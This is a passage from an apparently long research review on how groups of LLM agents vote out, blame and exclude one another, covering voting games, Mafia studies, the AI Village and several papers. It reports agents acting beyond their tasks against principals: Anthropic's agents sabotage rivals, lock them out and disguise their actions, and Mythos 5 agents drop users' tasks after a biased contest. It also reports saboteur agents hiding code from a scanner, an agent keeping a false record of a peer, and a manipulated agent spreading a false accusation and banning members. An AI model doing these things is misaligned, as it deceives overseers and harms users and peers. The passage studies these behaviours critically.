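The timing of a removal affected votes more than whether the agent to be removed was named. Naming the agent mattered mainly when that agent was the voter. It reduced support for deferred removal from 53.8% to 15.3% when the agent was the voter, but only from 56.1% to 50.6% when the agent was a peer.

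Preferring the deferred law can be reasonable, because the stock might never fall to 10 and then nobody would have to go. It is harder to justify letting the name affect the vote, since voters could have worked out the likely victim from the catch figures. Deferral also did not make these laws harmless in the live games, where 24 of the 66 deferred removal laws enacted across all versions of the game were in runs that later removed a member.

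### How short notes changed the vote

Rehm also asked the models to vote on a law that simply removed one named agent, either the voter or a peer. In the fatal version, the lake's capacity stayed at 56 units for all 12 rounds. Taking 28 units in each of the first 11 rounds and emptying the lake in the last yields 364 units. Five agents need 420 units and four need 336, so removing one would let the rest survive. Other versions had enough for all five.

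Some voters read a short note before voting. The table shows a selection from 5,760 votes. It combines all three levels of scarcity, except in the last column.

| Note | Votes to remove a peer | Votes to remove itself | Votes to remove itself, fatal scarcity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 15.0% | 33.8% |
| Duty to the community | 56.2% | 51.2% | 91.2% |
| Self-interest | 62.9% | 0.8% | 2.5% |
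| The removed agent will not survive | 39.6% | 7.9% | 22.5% |
| Removal requires due process | 22.5% | 5.0% | 13.8% |

Under fatal scarcity, the notes about duty and self-interest moved the willingness to leave by almost 90 points. Rehm attributes the swing to "a single sentence of framing", but both notes were several sentences long. The note about duty also praised hard rules that make a member leave and promised a reward for sacrifice, so Rehm treats its effect as an upper limit on what framing can do.

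Requiring due process reduced votes to remove a peer by about 28 points, compared with 10 when agents learned that the peer would die. The due-process note allowed removal only after a documented violation, public evidence and an earlier warning. The proposed law met none of these conditions, so the agents that voted against it may just have been following the rules. More than a fifth of the votes still favored removal, even though it broke those rules.

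Agents reported an ethical concern on more than 90% of ballots under every note, so an agent's stated concern is a poor predictor of its vote.

### A reserve instead of a removal

A shared reserve made proposals to remove named members rare. Rehm gave some groups under fatal scarcity a treasury of 100 units, which they could distribute by law. Five agents need 7 more units a round than a lake of capacity 56 can sustain, so the treasury could cover the gap for 14 rounds, longer than the game lasts. Laws that named a victim fell from 118 of 631 proposals without the treasury to 15 of 824 with it, and none of the 15 passed. Eleven of the 40 groups finished without starvation, ten of them with all five members.

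When the models could reason at length before proposing laws and voting, 11 of 40 groups avoided starvation, all by removing members. The other change had the same success rate but kept groups together. Extended reasoning made groups more willing to vote members out, raising the pass rate from 1.7% to 12.9% for removals that named a member and from 10.3% to 55.6% for deferred removals.

These results come from groups of five in one kind of game, with five runs per model in each condition. In the replayed votes, the agents had no prior conversation or shared history, which could make removing a peer easier or harder.

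### When every agent must name a peer

The exclusion game in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* requires each agent to name another to remove in every round, even though no agent has done anything wrong. Each agent also sends a message to two peers every round. An agent leaves when it receives about two thirds of the votes. The group wins if it shrinks to a set size in time, for example from twelve agents to three within 20 rounds.

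The agents ran on up to five open models. Some groups saw no labels, while others saw each agent's model family, a false family or an arbitrary color. The researchers recorded how often the recipient of a message then voted for the sender's target. They used this to identify blocs of agents that followed each other's votes, then scored how well the blocs matched the labels, from about 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The score was 0.02 to 0.08 without labels, 0.55 to 0.76 with true family names, and up to 0.95 with colors.

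Labels also made the groups less likely to win the game. Among groups of twelve, 82.5% won without labels and 50% won with true family names. The voting threshold may explain part of this drop. Removing an agent takes eight of the twelve votes, so if the group splits into four blocs of three, at least three blocs must agree on whom to remove.

Some agents explicitly chose targets by label. In one run, an agent that had been told it was a Gemma model proposed removing a member of the "Gpt" side to cut that side from three members to two. But *Prompted Identity* does not report whom the groups removed, so we can't tell whether the votes converged on predictable targets. A simple check would be to look at the survivors' labels. If twelve agents in four equal groups shrank to three at random, all three would share a label in 4 of the 220 possible sets of survivors, or 1.8%. A much higher share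 across runs would mean that blocs were protecting their own members and removing everyone else.

An ambiguity in the prompt could also explain the blocs. The prompt told each agent that "You WIN the game" if few enough agents remained, but didn't make clear whether removed agents would win too. An agent that thought it had to survive to win would need allies, and a shared label is an easy way to find them. In that case, the agents would have used the labels to coordinate and might not have had any preference for their in-group.

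### Wrongful removals in Mafia and similar games

In the party game Mafia and its variant Werewolf, the group also has to vote members out, but a hidden minority is working against the rest. These players, the mafia or the werewolves, know each other and kill another player each night. During the day, all the players discuss whom they suspect and vote one out. The experimenter knows everyone's role and can therefore compare the group's accuracy with chance. If three of 16 players are mafia, a random vote will remove one of them 19% of the time.

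Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Communication Shapes Collective Inference in Self-Adapting LLM Societies*, analyzed 7,416 Mafia games with groups of 8 to 100 agents, nearly all running on Claude Haiku 4.5. In some games, all agents wrote their daily statements at the same time. In others, they spoke in turn and could read what earlier speakers had said, or they voted without any discussion. Groups were better at finding the mafia with simultaneous statements than with no discussion in all nine combinations of group size and mafia size tested. Taking turns removed most of this advantage.

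One reason agents voted out a member was that it had spoken first. Later speakers named the first speaker in 49% of their statements, and the group voted that agent out 1.66 times as often as chance would predict. In a group of 16, this would raise its risk of removal on a given day from about 6% to 10%. The first speaker was usually innocent. The software chose the starting seat at random, so the agent's role or earlier conduct can't easily explain the difference. When agents wrote simultaneously and the order had no meaning, the agent listed first faced no extra risk.

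Large majorities were also unreliable evidence of guilt. At least three quarters of the votes fell on one player on about 13% to 14% of days, whether agents wrote simultaneously or took turns. These majorities fell on the mafia 2.53 times as often as chance when agents wrote simultaneously, but only 1.08 times as often when they took turns. The unanimous vote against GPT-5 in the AI Village may also be weak evidence of guilt, because agents there could read each other's messages too.

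The groups' votes became less accurate with experience. In their first games with simultaneous statements, 91% of innocent agents announced that they were citizens, but only 30% of the mafia did. The first vote removed a mafia member three times as often as chance, mostly because the groups voted out agents that had made no such claim. After every game, the agents rewrote their strategy notes and passed them on to the next game. Within two generations, most innocent agents had stopped announcing their role, and the first vote later became almost no better than chance. In a separate test with 16 players, groups that inherited sixty generations of notes generally did worse than groups with none.

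Speaking order affected the outcome in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (2025), which used a version of Mafia with four players and a single day. The mafia player won 41.5% of the games in which it spoke last, compared with 35.4% overall. Names had a smaller effect. Across 14,000 games, players called Bob won 56.0% of the time and players called Diana 53.8%. The paper attributes this gap to some names attracting more trust.

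The style of an agent's messages seems to matter less. In *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) rewrote one speaker's messages in Werewolf to make the language simpler, richer, blunter or more polite, while trying to keep the content the same. They then replayed the day from a saved point, 4,335 times in all. The changes did not affect how much others trusted the speaker, and no effect on votes remained significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. About 14% of votes changed even in replays without any rewriting, so a single changed vote is weak evidence that the rewriting caused it.

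Agents can also do much worse than chance. In *The Traitors* (Curvo, 2025), three of ten agents were traitors. Innocent agents running on GPT-4o named a traitor in only 10% of their votes, although random guessing would have been right about a third of the time. On average, 93% of the traitors survived. Innocent agents running on DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini named a traitor in about 55% of their votes. All three models are now old, and Curvo ran only ten games with each.

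In *Triadic Werewolf* (2026), one player was a Jester, and the werewolves lost if players voted it out. The prompts warned players not to remove someone just for looking suspicious, because it might be the Jester. Werewolves running on GPT-4.1 still voted against or attacked the Jester in nearly every game. They may not have recognized it, since another model that read the transcripts identified the Jester only 25% of the time, no better than guessing among the four roles.

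Talking too much may also attract votes, but the evidence comes mostly from people. *Time to Talk* (Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky, 2025) found that in 21 games of Mafia, the most talkative players were the most likely to be voted out. Each game had 7 to 12 players, but only one was an agent, running on Llama 3.1 8B, and the software encouraged it to speak about as often as everyone else. Talking may not have caused the removals, because players under suspicion have more reason to defend themselves. An experimenter could test whether it does among agents by randomly giving some of them more turns to speak.

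### Adding "nobody" to the ballot

The optional votes in the fishery could show whether agents wanted to remove anyone, but only six laws with a named victim passed in the 120 runs that had no extended reasoning, dictator or reserve. That is too few to show which members the groups preferred to remove. The replayed votes don't show this either, because Rehm had already chosen the victim.

Compulsory votes produce far more removals than optional ones. A group of twelve that wins the exclusion game removes nine members, so 50 runs could produce hundreds of removals to compare with random selection. Because these removals are forced, they cannot show that agents are inclined to exclude one another.

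A modified exclusion game could measure both whether agents exclude and whom they choose. The experimenter would add "nobody" to the ballot, drop the reward for shrinking the group and keep the labels. If agents chose "nobody" when they could but mostly named outsiders when they had to name someone, the labels would influence whom they exclude but not whether they exclude anyone. If agents kept voting outsiders out even when they could choose "nobody", that would be much stronger evidence of a tendency to exclude.

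## What happens when agents work together for hours or weeks?

In groups that run for hours or weeks, agents have voted out innocent peers, blamed colleagues and sabotaged each other's work. Most of these cases come from settings that gave the agents a reason for suspicion or conflict, and observers often picked them out because they were striking, so they are poor evidence of how common such behavior is. But they show how an accusation arises, how the group responds and what remains in memory afterwards. Experiments built on single decisions leave this out.

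### The sabotage game in the AI Village

On March 5, 2026, the AI Village's organizers told its 12 agents to build a role-playing game together by March 13. AI Digest's *Develop a turn-based RPG together while voting out Easter Egg saboteurs!* (2026) reproduces the instructions. Each morning, any agent that secretly rolled a 1 on a die became a saboteur and tried to sneak "Easter eggs" (anything a person would recognize as a reference to an egg) into the code. The other agents were villagers, who had to improve the game and keep the eggs out.

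An agent could call a meeting if three others agreed. The group then had five minutes to discuss its suspicions and vote. The agent with the most votes moved to a separate chat room and did no more work on the game that day. If the vote was tied, everyone stayed. Shortly before the end of the day, all the agents met again and revealed their roles, and the next morning everyone rolled again.

Each of the 12 agents has a one-in-six chance of being a saboteur, so there should be two saboteurs on an average day, and a random vote would remove a saboteur one time in six. On about one day in nine there would be no saboteur, and any removal would be a mistake.

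Tekofsky names the agents that played saboteur and one that others wrongly accused:

| Agents | Role | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Saboteur | Caught |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 | Saboteur | Got an egg into the game undetected |
| GPT-5 | Never a saboteur | Voted out |

Kozobarich describes the removal of another agent, Claude Code, after a technical failure. It ran on Opus 4.5 but was separate from the agent called Claude Opus 4.5. Tekofsky doesn't list it as a saboteur, so this was probably a second mistake. If the group's only other removals were the four saboteurs it caught, four of its six removals were correct, far better than chance. But Tekofsky lists the agents and not the votes, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

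Some of the saboteurs were also easy to catch. Haiku 4.5 announced its plan in the group chat. Opus 4.5 added foods with names like "farmFreshOmelet", and an automated scanner flagged the word "omelet". GPT-5.1 had the role of saboteur, so catching it was correct under the rules, but by Tekofsky's account it lost its nerve and forgot to sabotage anything.

The two successful saboteurs looked like good colleagues. According to AI Digest's summary of the game, Opus 4.6 made 13 legitimate sets of changes on a day when it was a saboteur. It hid its egg as a shape drawn on the screen with numbers alone, so a scanner looking for suspicious words could not detect it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote this summary, which carries a warning about possible inaccuracies. If the summary is right, the agents were better at catching clumsy saboteurs than skillful ones. Tekofsky notes that incompetence could look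 like sabotage to the more capable agents, and both mistaken removals followed technical problems.

### How the group came to remove GPT-5

On the first day, technical problems kept GPT-5 quiet, and the other agents became wary of it. On the second day, DeepSeek-V3.2 examined GPT-5's badly indented script, which contained no visible reference to an egg. According to Kozobarich, DeepSeek assigned the letters E and G to the irregular spaces, got the string EGGEEEGEEGGEEG and treated it as a possible hidden signature.

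Because every space has to be an E or a G, "EGG" is likely to appear by chance. If each of the 14 letters were chosen at random, "EGG" would appear at least once in 90% of such strings, and an average of 1.5 times per string. It appears twice in DeepSeek's string. The pattern would therefore have been weak evidence even if DeepSeek had fixed its method of assigning letters in advance, but it made up the method while looking for evidence against GPT-5.

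Every other agent went along with the accusation, and GPT-5 apologized. The vote against Opus 4.5, which really had added the omelets, was also unanimous, according to AI Digest's summary. The vote counts alone therefore couldn't show which removal was mistaken.

The rules partly explain this. Villagers had five minutes to decide, and removals lasted only until the end of the day, so a villager could reasonably vote on weak evidence. But the rules didn't require the others to accept DeepSeek's reading of the script. DeepSeek's standing in the group may have helped persuade them. According to AI Digest, the agents had elected it leader for a week about two months earlier, with seven of the eight votes in a runoff.

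The group didn't always believe accusations, however. At another point in the game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accidentally wrote in a progress update that it had rolled a 1 and was a saboteur. Opus 4.5 noticed, and Opus 4.6 produced the timestamped logs. Sonnet 4.5 insisted that the others were confusing its private memory with the public chat. Some agents couldn't find the message, and Opus 4.5 apologized for "amplifying unverified information". Kozobarich writes that by the end of the day the group had lost confidence in its own records.

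The same agents accepted an invented pattern as evidence against an innocent peer and came to doubt a written confession from a guilty one. The confident party was the accuser in the first case and the accused in the second, and each time the other party apologized. Two cases can't establish that confidence made the difference, but they show that the strength of the evidence didn't decide the outcome.

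### A technical failure remembered as a lie

The other mistaken removal is more worrying in one respect, because the group did not fully correct its records after learning the truth. Claude Code had a technical failure during the game, and the others voted it out. The next day, an administrator told them that the failure had been real. The agents acknowledged this but decided to let their vote stand. One of them later wrote in its memory that Claude Code had been "falsely claiming platform issues".

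The removal had already ended under the rules, so letting the vote stand made no practical difference. The memory entry could matter more, because it recorded a confirmed software fault as dishonesty by a peer. An agent that read it weeks later would have a reason to distrust Claude Code and would see no sign that anyone had contradicted the claim. Kozobarich doesn't report that the entry affected any later decision, and only one agent is known to have written it.

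Agents in the Village also held on to another false belief after people corrected it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people during one of the weekly projects. The list never existed, but belief in it spread through shared files without any agent needing to send a message about it. Agents' memories and files then preserved the belief despite repeated corrections by humans.

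The Village's human operators also excluded an agent, banning o3 after it had spread false information for months. They based the ban on repeated conduct that they could check. The agents' decision about Claude Code had no such basis, and they kept it even when given a better account of what had happened.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro blames its colleagues

Agents in the Village have also blamed their peers during ordinary work. *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro*, by Kozobarich and Horwitz, describes a Village project on reducing global poverty in which Gemini 2.5 Pro appointed itself coordinator. It told others "Your goal is countermanded" and said it would wait until a colleague took responsibility for a document and fixed it. When things went wrong, it blamed other models' logic and abilities without examining its own contributions.

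This resembles asymmetric blame, but nobody counted what share of the project's errors were Gemini's. A coordinator also has a legitimate reason to ask others to fix their work. The evidence that Gemini was unfair is the observers' judgment that it overlooked its own part in the errors.

Gemini blamed its peers, but it mostly blamed the software. It once led the group through a week of debugging in which the agents documented 26 supposed bugs. After the Village's director explained that most of the problems were user error, Gemini blamed itself instead, and wrote in its memory that the correction had "fundamentally invalidated my entire operational framework". During a later chess tournament, it again reported bugs, accused the staff of not taking it seriously and withdrew. These swings suggest a general tendency to give dramatic explanations for failures, more than a fixation on any one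 colleague.

Gemini's displayed reasoning is not a reliable guide either. During a competitive project, Gemini wrote in the chat to congratulate the leading agents, but its displayed reasoning contained the words "smug bastards" about DeepSeek and Sonnet 4.5. Kozobarich and Horwitz suspect that a smaller model had rewritten the reasoning before it was displayed, so the insult may have come from that model rather than Gemini.

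Kozobarich and Horwitz are enthusiasts unaffiliated with the project, and they say their account is far from rigorous. They watched for many hours and chose the most memorable incidents. Kozobarich also wrote the account of Claude Code's removal, so the two articles are not independent sources.

### Three copies, three incompatible instructions

In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026), Anthropic deliberately created a conflict between three copies of the same Claude model. It based the setup on behavior it had seen in real use. Each agent had to rewrite the same program in a different language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript. All three worked on one shared copy of the program, and none knew at first that the others existed. Each run lasted four hours, and Anthropic did 120 runs with each model.

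Each agent kept finding that something had undone its work. The agents were right that others were interfering, but quickly assumed the obstruction was deliberate, when the others were only following their own instructions. All the models Anthropic tested then began to sabotage their rivals while protecting their own work. They stopped each other's programs, cut off each other's access, and disguised some of their actions, including by making them look like another agent's.

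Anthropic sorted the runs by how they ended:

| Outcome | What happened |
|---|---|
| Force | One agent locked the others out |
| Passivity | All but one of the agents refused to continue |
| Truce | All the agents agreed to a resolution, by standing down or in some other way |
| Not settled | The conflict was still going when time ran out |

With Mythos 5, 98% of the runs (about 118 of 120) ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended in force or were never settled. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models usually settled within two hours.

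The figure for Mythos 5 reflects how the conflicts ended more than how the agents behaved before that. In some runs, one agent locked the others out before reversing this and agreeing to a truce, and Anthropic counted these runs as truces. It notes that Mythos-class models often locked out the others before resolving the conflict productively. An agent that is better at carrying out its plans can also exclude its peers faster, and the harm done before a truce may be hard to reverse outside an experiment.

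Agents that reached a truce had usually worked out that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. Many apologized in writing, removed their harmful code, explained the conflict and asked for a human to intervene. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had not. By contrast, when an administrator gave the Claude Code agents a harmless explanation, one of them still recorded a lie.

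Some truces were bad for the users who gave the agents their instructions. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which language performed best, and the losers gave up their original tasks. In one of these runs, the Rust agent reasoned about which measures would seem neutral but favor Rust, and the losing agents accepted the contest it had helped to bias.

This is the best-controlled evidence of hostility in agents working over several hours, because Anthropic repeated the same conflict and gave every agent an ordinary programming task. Its scope is still narrow, because the agents could not all carry out their instructions, they were always three copies of one model, and every model came from Anthropic. An agent had to shut out both rivals to win by force, so the lockouts don't show whom it would have singled out given a choice. They do show that agents can come to exclude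 each other without group labels or a game about traitors, because each treats the others' work as an attack on its own.

### Spreading a false accusation on request

In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers tried to manipulate a small group of agents over two weeks in February. The agents had email accounts, files, persistent memories and a shared chat server. In a test after the two weeks ended, one researcher posed as the owner of Ash, an agent running on Kimi K2.5. The researcher claimed that someone named Haman Harasha was threatening to harm the owner and all Jews, and told Ash to warn everyone it could. The name is Hebrew for "Haman the Wicked", the villain of the Book of Esther.

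Ash emailed all its contacts and tried to publish the accusation on Moltbook. The post failed only because Ash's account was suspended for an unrelated reason. Within minutes, recipients of the email were asking the researchers about it.

The case shows how far one agent can spread a false accusation, but the targeting did not emerge from the group. A person invented the claim, impersonated someone with authority and ordered Ash to distribute it. The accusation also targeted a human, not another agent.

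Another case in the study led to actual exclusion, again because a person manipulated the agent. A researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server and store a link to the document in memory. The researcher could still edit the document, and later added a list of banned members with invented offenses. When asked to enforce the bans, Ash removed members from the server, including some of the researchers. An outsider would have seen an agent expelling people for violence and breaches of privacy under a written rule.

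The closest the agents came to spontaneously sharing reputations was a warning about a human. A researcher separately asked two agents running on Claude Opus 4.6, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Doug refused, but Mira complied. Their owner then reminded both to check their email, and they posted summaries of their recent activity in a shared channel. After reading Mira's summary, Doug warned Mira, unprompted, that the researcher was using the same approach on both of them to probe their systems. Mira replied that it would refuse such requests in future.

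Doug's warning was reasonable, because the researcher had made the same request to both agents. It was also potentially useful to Mira, although Shapira and colleagues found no lasting record of the new policy in Mira's memory. The same channel could just as easily have carried a false warning. Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures are possible and did not estimate how often they happen, so we can't infer from these cases how many false warnings agents would pass on if no person had made them up.

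### Feuds in simulated towns

The company Emergence AI built simulated towns in which ten agents live together for 15 days. The agents have homes, money, jobs and a town hall, and can propose laws, form relationships, steal, fight, set fire to buildings and vote to remove a member. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) compared five towns with the same roles and starting conditions. Four towns each used a single model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth mixed all four.

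In the Grok town, hostility started on the first day. An agent called Blackbox punched another called Anchor, which hit back within the same minute. About an hour later, a third agent, Flora, threatened Anchor and stole its credits, and Anchor threatened to put a bounty on Flora. Anchor received three hostile acts from two agents in 73 minutes. That fits the definition of targeting, but Akkil and colleagues chose this excerpt to illustrate violence, so it doesn't show whether Anchor received more than its share of attacks over the whole run.

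The prompts encouraged some of this behavior. They told Anchor, the town's "conflict mediator", to create productive conflict, including through physical confrontations. Flora's role encouraged it to use its resources to win loyalty or "destabilize rivals". Every agent also had a need for influence. It could satisfy this need by publishing or passing laws, but also by punching or intimidating others, although the prompt called physical violence criminal. So an agent that threatened a peer was using a method the designers had suggested.

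The Claude town used the same prompts and recorded no punches, thefts or arson in 15 days, so the prompts did not make violence inevitable. The difference suggests that the model mattered, even though the prompts made hostility more likely. Akkil and colleagues report one representative run per town and say that the general pattern held in repeated runs, though the numbers varied.

Emergence AI's claims about intimidation are broader than its evidence. Its May 2026 web report, *Emergence World*, said that Claude agents became coercive in the mixed town and might have learned this from their peers. The paper shows that only one of the two Claude agents, Kade, committed such acts, three times in 4,122 actions. All three were against Flora, which ran on Gemini in this town. On the tenth day, after Flora had burned down Kade's home and twice burned the library, Kade threatened Flora once and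 stole from it twice.

Akkil and colleagues call this "normative drift", meaning that an agent's conduct shifts toward the norms of the group around it. Retaliation is a simpler explanation. Kade attacked only Flora, which had attacked it, so its focus on Flora was not fixation either. Nobody burned down an agent's home in the Claude town, so the comparison doesn't show how Claude agents there would have responded to the same provocation. An experimenter could separate drift from retaliation by surrounding a Claude agent with peers that attack one another but leave it alone.

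The counts are also rough. The paper attributes 28 arsons to Flora in its table and 56 in its narrative. It records 237 violent acts, thefts and arsons in the mixed town, while the company's web report lists 352 crimes.

There is less evidence about alliances. Agents could label each other as a friend, collaborator or rival, among other options, and their prompts listed these relationships at every turn. Agents in the Gemini town labeled 43 of the 90 possible relationships, counting each direction separately. Akkil and colleagues call these "bonds", but the count includes rivals as well as best friends, so it doesn't measure alliances.

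The clearest partnership was between Kade and Lovely, the two Claude agents in the mixed town, which built on each other's research and wrote a letter welcoming a new member that never arrived. A single pair can't show that agents favor their own model, and these two had few other partners because only three of the town's ten agents survived the 15 days.

Emergence AI reports that an agent named Mira, unrelated to the Mira in *Agents of Chaos*, cast the deciding vote for its own removal after relationships and government in its town broke down. In its diary, Mira called this "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". The company describes it as voluntary self-termination.

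A removal needed the support of 70% of the agents, so Mira's vote could be decisive only because others had already voted the same way. The vote was therefore also a group decision to exclude a member, and whether it was fair depends on what Mira had done. If it took place in the mixed town, the other agents had plenty to object to, since Mira committed 102 of the 237 offenses recorded there. The web report omits the proposal's stated reasons and the other agents' votes, which would be needed to tell a sanction from an unfair removal. Agents in Rehm's fishery experiment also sometimes voted for their own removal, but the researcher could count how often they did so and change the conditions. Mira's vote is a single event, and the company does not claim to know what caused it.

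## How does a small bias become a group-wide pattern?

A unanimous vote like the one against GPT-5 in the AI Village can have several causes. The agents may have followed an accusation they could all see. Agents running on the same or related models may have leaned toward the same suspect before anyone spoke. Notes from an earlier day may have kept a suspicion going, or a role may have made one agent an obvious target. The vote count is the same in every case, but an experimenter can separate these explanations by changing one part of the setup and running the group again.

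| Mechanism | How the agents come to agree | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Social influence | Each agent follows accusations it can see | Hide earlier accusations; agreement should drop |
| Shared bias | Copies of one model lean toward the same target | Hide earlier accusations; agreement should remain, but change with the names or the model |
| Feedback through memory | Records of one round affect the next | Delete the records; the next round should start afresh |
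| Assigned roles | A role invites hostility, or makes an agent a likely target | Swap the roles; the hostility should move with them |
| Habits learned from human text | The situation resembles a familiar story | Describe the same situation in unfamiliar terms; the pattern should weaken |

### Three accusers and five suspects

Suppose three agents each accuse one of five innocent peers. If they choose independently and at random, all three accuse the same peer 4% of the time (5 × 1/5 × 1/5 × 1/5).

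Now each accuser sees the earlier accusations. Each of the five peers starts with a weight of 1, each accusation adds 3 to its target's weight, and an accuser's chance of naming a peer is that peer's share of the total. The first accuser picks a peer at random. That peer now has 4 of the 8 units of weight, so the second accuser names it half the time. If so, it has 7 of 11 units when the third accuser chooses. All three therefore name the same peer about 32% of the time (4/8 × 7/11), although none of them was biased against that peer at the start.

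A shared bias can produce similar agreement without any influence. If three accusers cannot see each other's choices, but each names one particular peer 60% of the time and the other four 10% each, all three name the same peer 22% of the time (0.6³ + 4 × 0.1³). If they start with the same bias and can also see each other's accusations, the two mechanisms combine and the figure rises to 47%.

| | Accusations visible | Accusations hidden |
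|---|---|---|
| No shared bias | 32% | 4% |
| Shared 60% tilt | 47% | 22% |

An experimenter can't tell from a single unanimous accusation which mechanism produced it. But over 50 runs without a shared bias, there should be about 16 unanimous accusations when accusations are visible and two when they are hidden. Influence alone should also make each of the five peers the target in about a fifth of the unanimous runs, because the first accuser chooses at random. With the tilt alone, the same peer should be the target in 98% of them.

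Memory can carry the pattern into the next day. If all three accusers named the same peer and their accusations stay in the prompt, that peer starts the next day with 10 of the 14 units of weight, so the first accuser will name it again 71% of the time. If the experimenter deletes the record, the figure is 20%. The false note about Claude Code's "platform issues" in a Village agent's memory could have had this kind of effect.

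Three agents that each notice the same mistake will agree that the target is at fault, even if they can't see each other's accusations. The experimenter still has to know what the target did to distinguish a real fault from bias.

### How strongly agents follow a majority

In 1951, the psychologist Solomon Asch had people answer simple questions after everyone else in the room had given the same wrong answer. They went along with the group on about 32% of these trials, which *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) uses as the human benchmark for models. A model that is often wrong anyway may appear to conform, so Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, asked the same question many times with and without a fabricated consensus and compared the two distributions of answers. They found that frontier models conform.

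In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) measured how this tendency affects a group. Each agent started with one of two opinions, neither better than the other. At each step, the software picked one agent, showed it the current opinion of every other agent and asked it to choose between the two. The prompt did not tell the agent to agree with anyone.

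The size of the majority is *m*, the number of agents holding the first opinion minus the number holding the second, divided by the size of the group. In a group split 60–40, *m* is 0.2. The chance that an agent chose the first opinion closely followed one formula in nearly every model:

*P(m) = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1]*

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, and β is the "majority force", or how strongly the model follows the majority. If β is 0, the agent chooses between the two options at random. With a 60–40 split, an agent with a β of 1 joins the majority about 60% of the time, so the majority barely changes. With a β of 3, the agent joins it 77% of the time, and the majority keeps growing. A β of 1 is therefore the threshold above which a group moves toward agreement.

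In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo agents reached full agreement in all 20 runs, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo agents never did. The study was published in *Science Advances* in 2026. AlphaGalileo's press release, *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, says that all ten models tended to follow the majority, but in the earlier preprint GPT-3.5 Turbo went somewhat against small majorities.

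### Telling conformity from bias

A follow-up used the same method to separate social influence from shared bias. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, replaced the neutral options with 100 pairs of opposing opinions and tested nine models. They added a second number, *h*, for a model's own leaning:

*P(m) = ½ {tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}*

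The bias affects an agent in the same way as extra support for one option. With an *h* of 0.2, an agent responds to an even split as it would respond to a 60–40 majority without the bias. The researchers could estimate both conformity and bias by showing agents majorities of different sizes, because conformity makes the response curve steeper while bias shifts it to one side.

In groups of 50 Gemma 3 27B agents, the outcome depended on both the model's bias and the opinions the agents started with. When the choice was between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", groups that started evenly split always settled on the first. When 70% of the agents started with "biological sex classification", some groups settled on that option and others on the first. When 90% did, nearly all groups kept it, despite the model's bias. When the choice was between renewable energy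 and fossil fuels, the bias was strong enough that groups settled on renewable energy from every starting point.

A group can get stuck against its own bias if β is above 1 and *h* is smaller than a certain limit:

*limit = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) × artanh √(1 − 1/β)*

The limit is about 0.27 when β is 2 and 0.43 when β is 3, so stronger conformity lets a group override a stronger bias. About 60% of the opinion pairs fell within the limit for Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. The prompt's wording changed both numbers somewhat, so an opinion pair near the limit could fall on either side of it.

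In De Marzo and colleagues' experiment, the agents remembered nothing from one turn to the next, and the software gave them new names each time. Yet when the researchers temporarily added agents that never changed their opinion, some groups kept that opinion after those agents left. An accusation could likewise persist after the agent that made it has left, even if no memory file mentions it, as long as the agents can see each other's current positions. To break such a pattern, the experimenter would have to hide those positions as well as delete the memories.

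Most pairs of models had positively correlated biases, and models from the same family usually agreed most. Mixing models from different developers should therefore weaken a shared bias, but may not remove it. If members of a mixed group still agree when they cannot see each other's accusations, they may share a bias.

It is less clear whether larger groups weaken conformity. In the 2024 preprint, β fell in most models as the group grew. Llama 3 70B agents stopped reaching agreement in practice above about 30 members, and GPT-4o agents above about 80. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes this to the difficulty of spotting a narrow majority in a long list. In its tests, agents followed a three-to-one majority at every group size, and only narrow majorities became harder to follow. De Marzo and colleagues had found no major differences when models just counted the opinions in such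 lists, which is evidence against that explanation. In the 2026 follow-up, which tested three newer models in groups of 20 to 500, β mostly held steady or rose, while the models' own biases shrank. A large group may therefore offer an accused agent little protection, especially once most members have turned against it.

### A bias that appears only after agents interact

The agents in these experiments could see the whole group, but a group-wide pattern can also emerge when each agent meets one partner at a time, as in the naming game. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) usually ran the game with 24 agents on the same model. At each step, the software paired two agents at random, and each chose a name from a list of letters without knowing the other's choice. If the names matched, each agent gained 100 points; otherwise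 each lost 50. Each agent saw its last five encounters in its prompt but was not told that it belonged to a larger group.

Agents earned points only for choosing the same name as their partner, yet whole groups settled on a single name in all four models tested (three versions of Llama and Claude 3.5 Sonnet). The groups also favored some names over others. In one version of the experiment, agents chose between Q and M. Agents with no history picked the two letters about equally often on every model, but groups settled on one letter more often than the other.

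Ashery and colleagues traced how this happened in Llama 3.1 70B. Agents chose M 50.8% of the time in their first encounter and 48.7% in their second, neither distinguishable from an even split, but 56.3% in their third. Agents that had matched their partner almost always kept their letter, and those that had failed to match almost always switched. After two failures in a row, however, agents favored M. Those that had tried M and then Q went back to M 85% of the time, but those that had tried Q and then M went back to Q only 45% of the time. Other agents then encountered M more often, which made it a better choice for them too.

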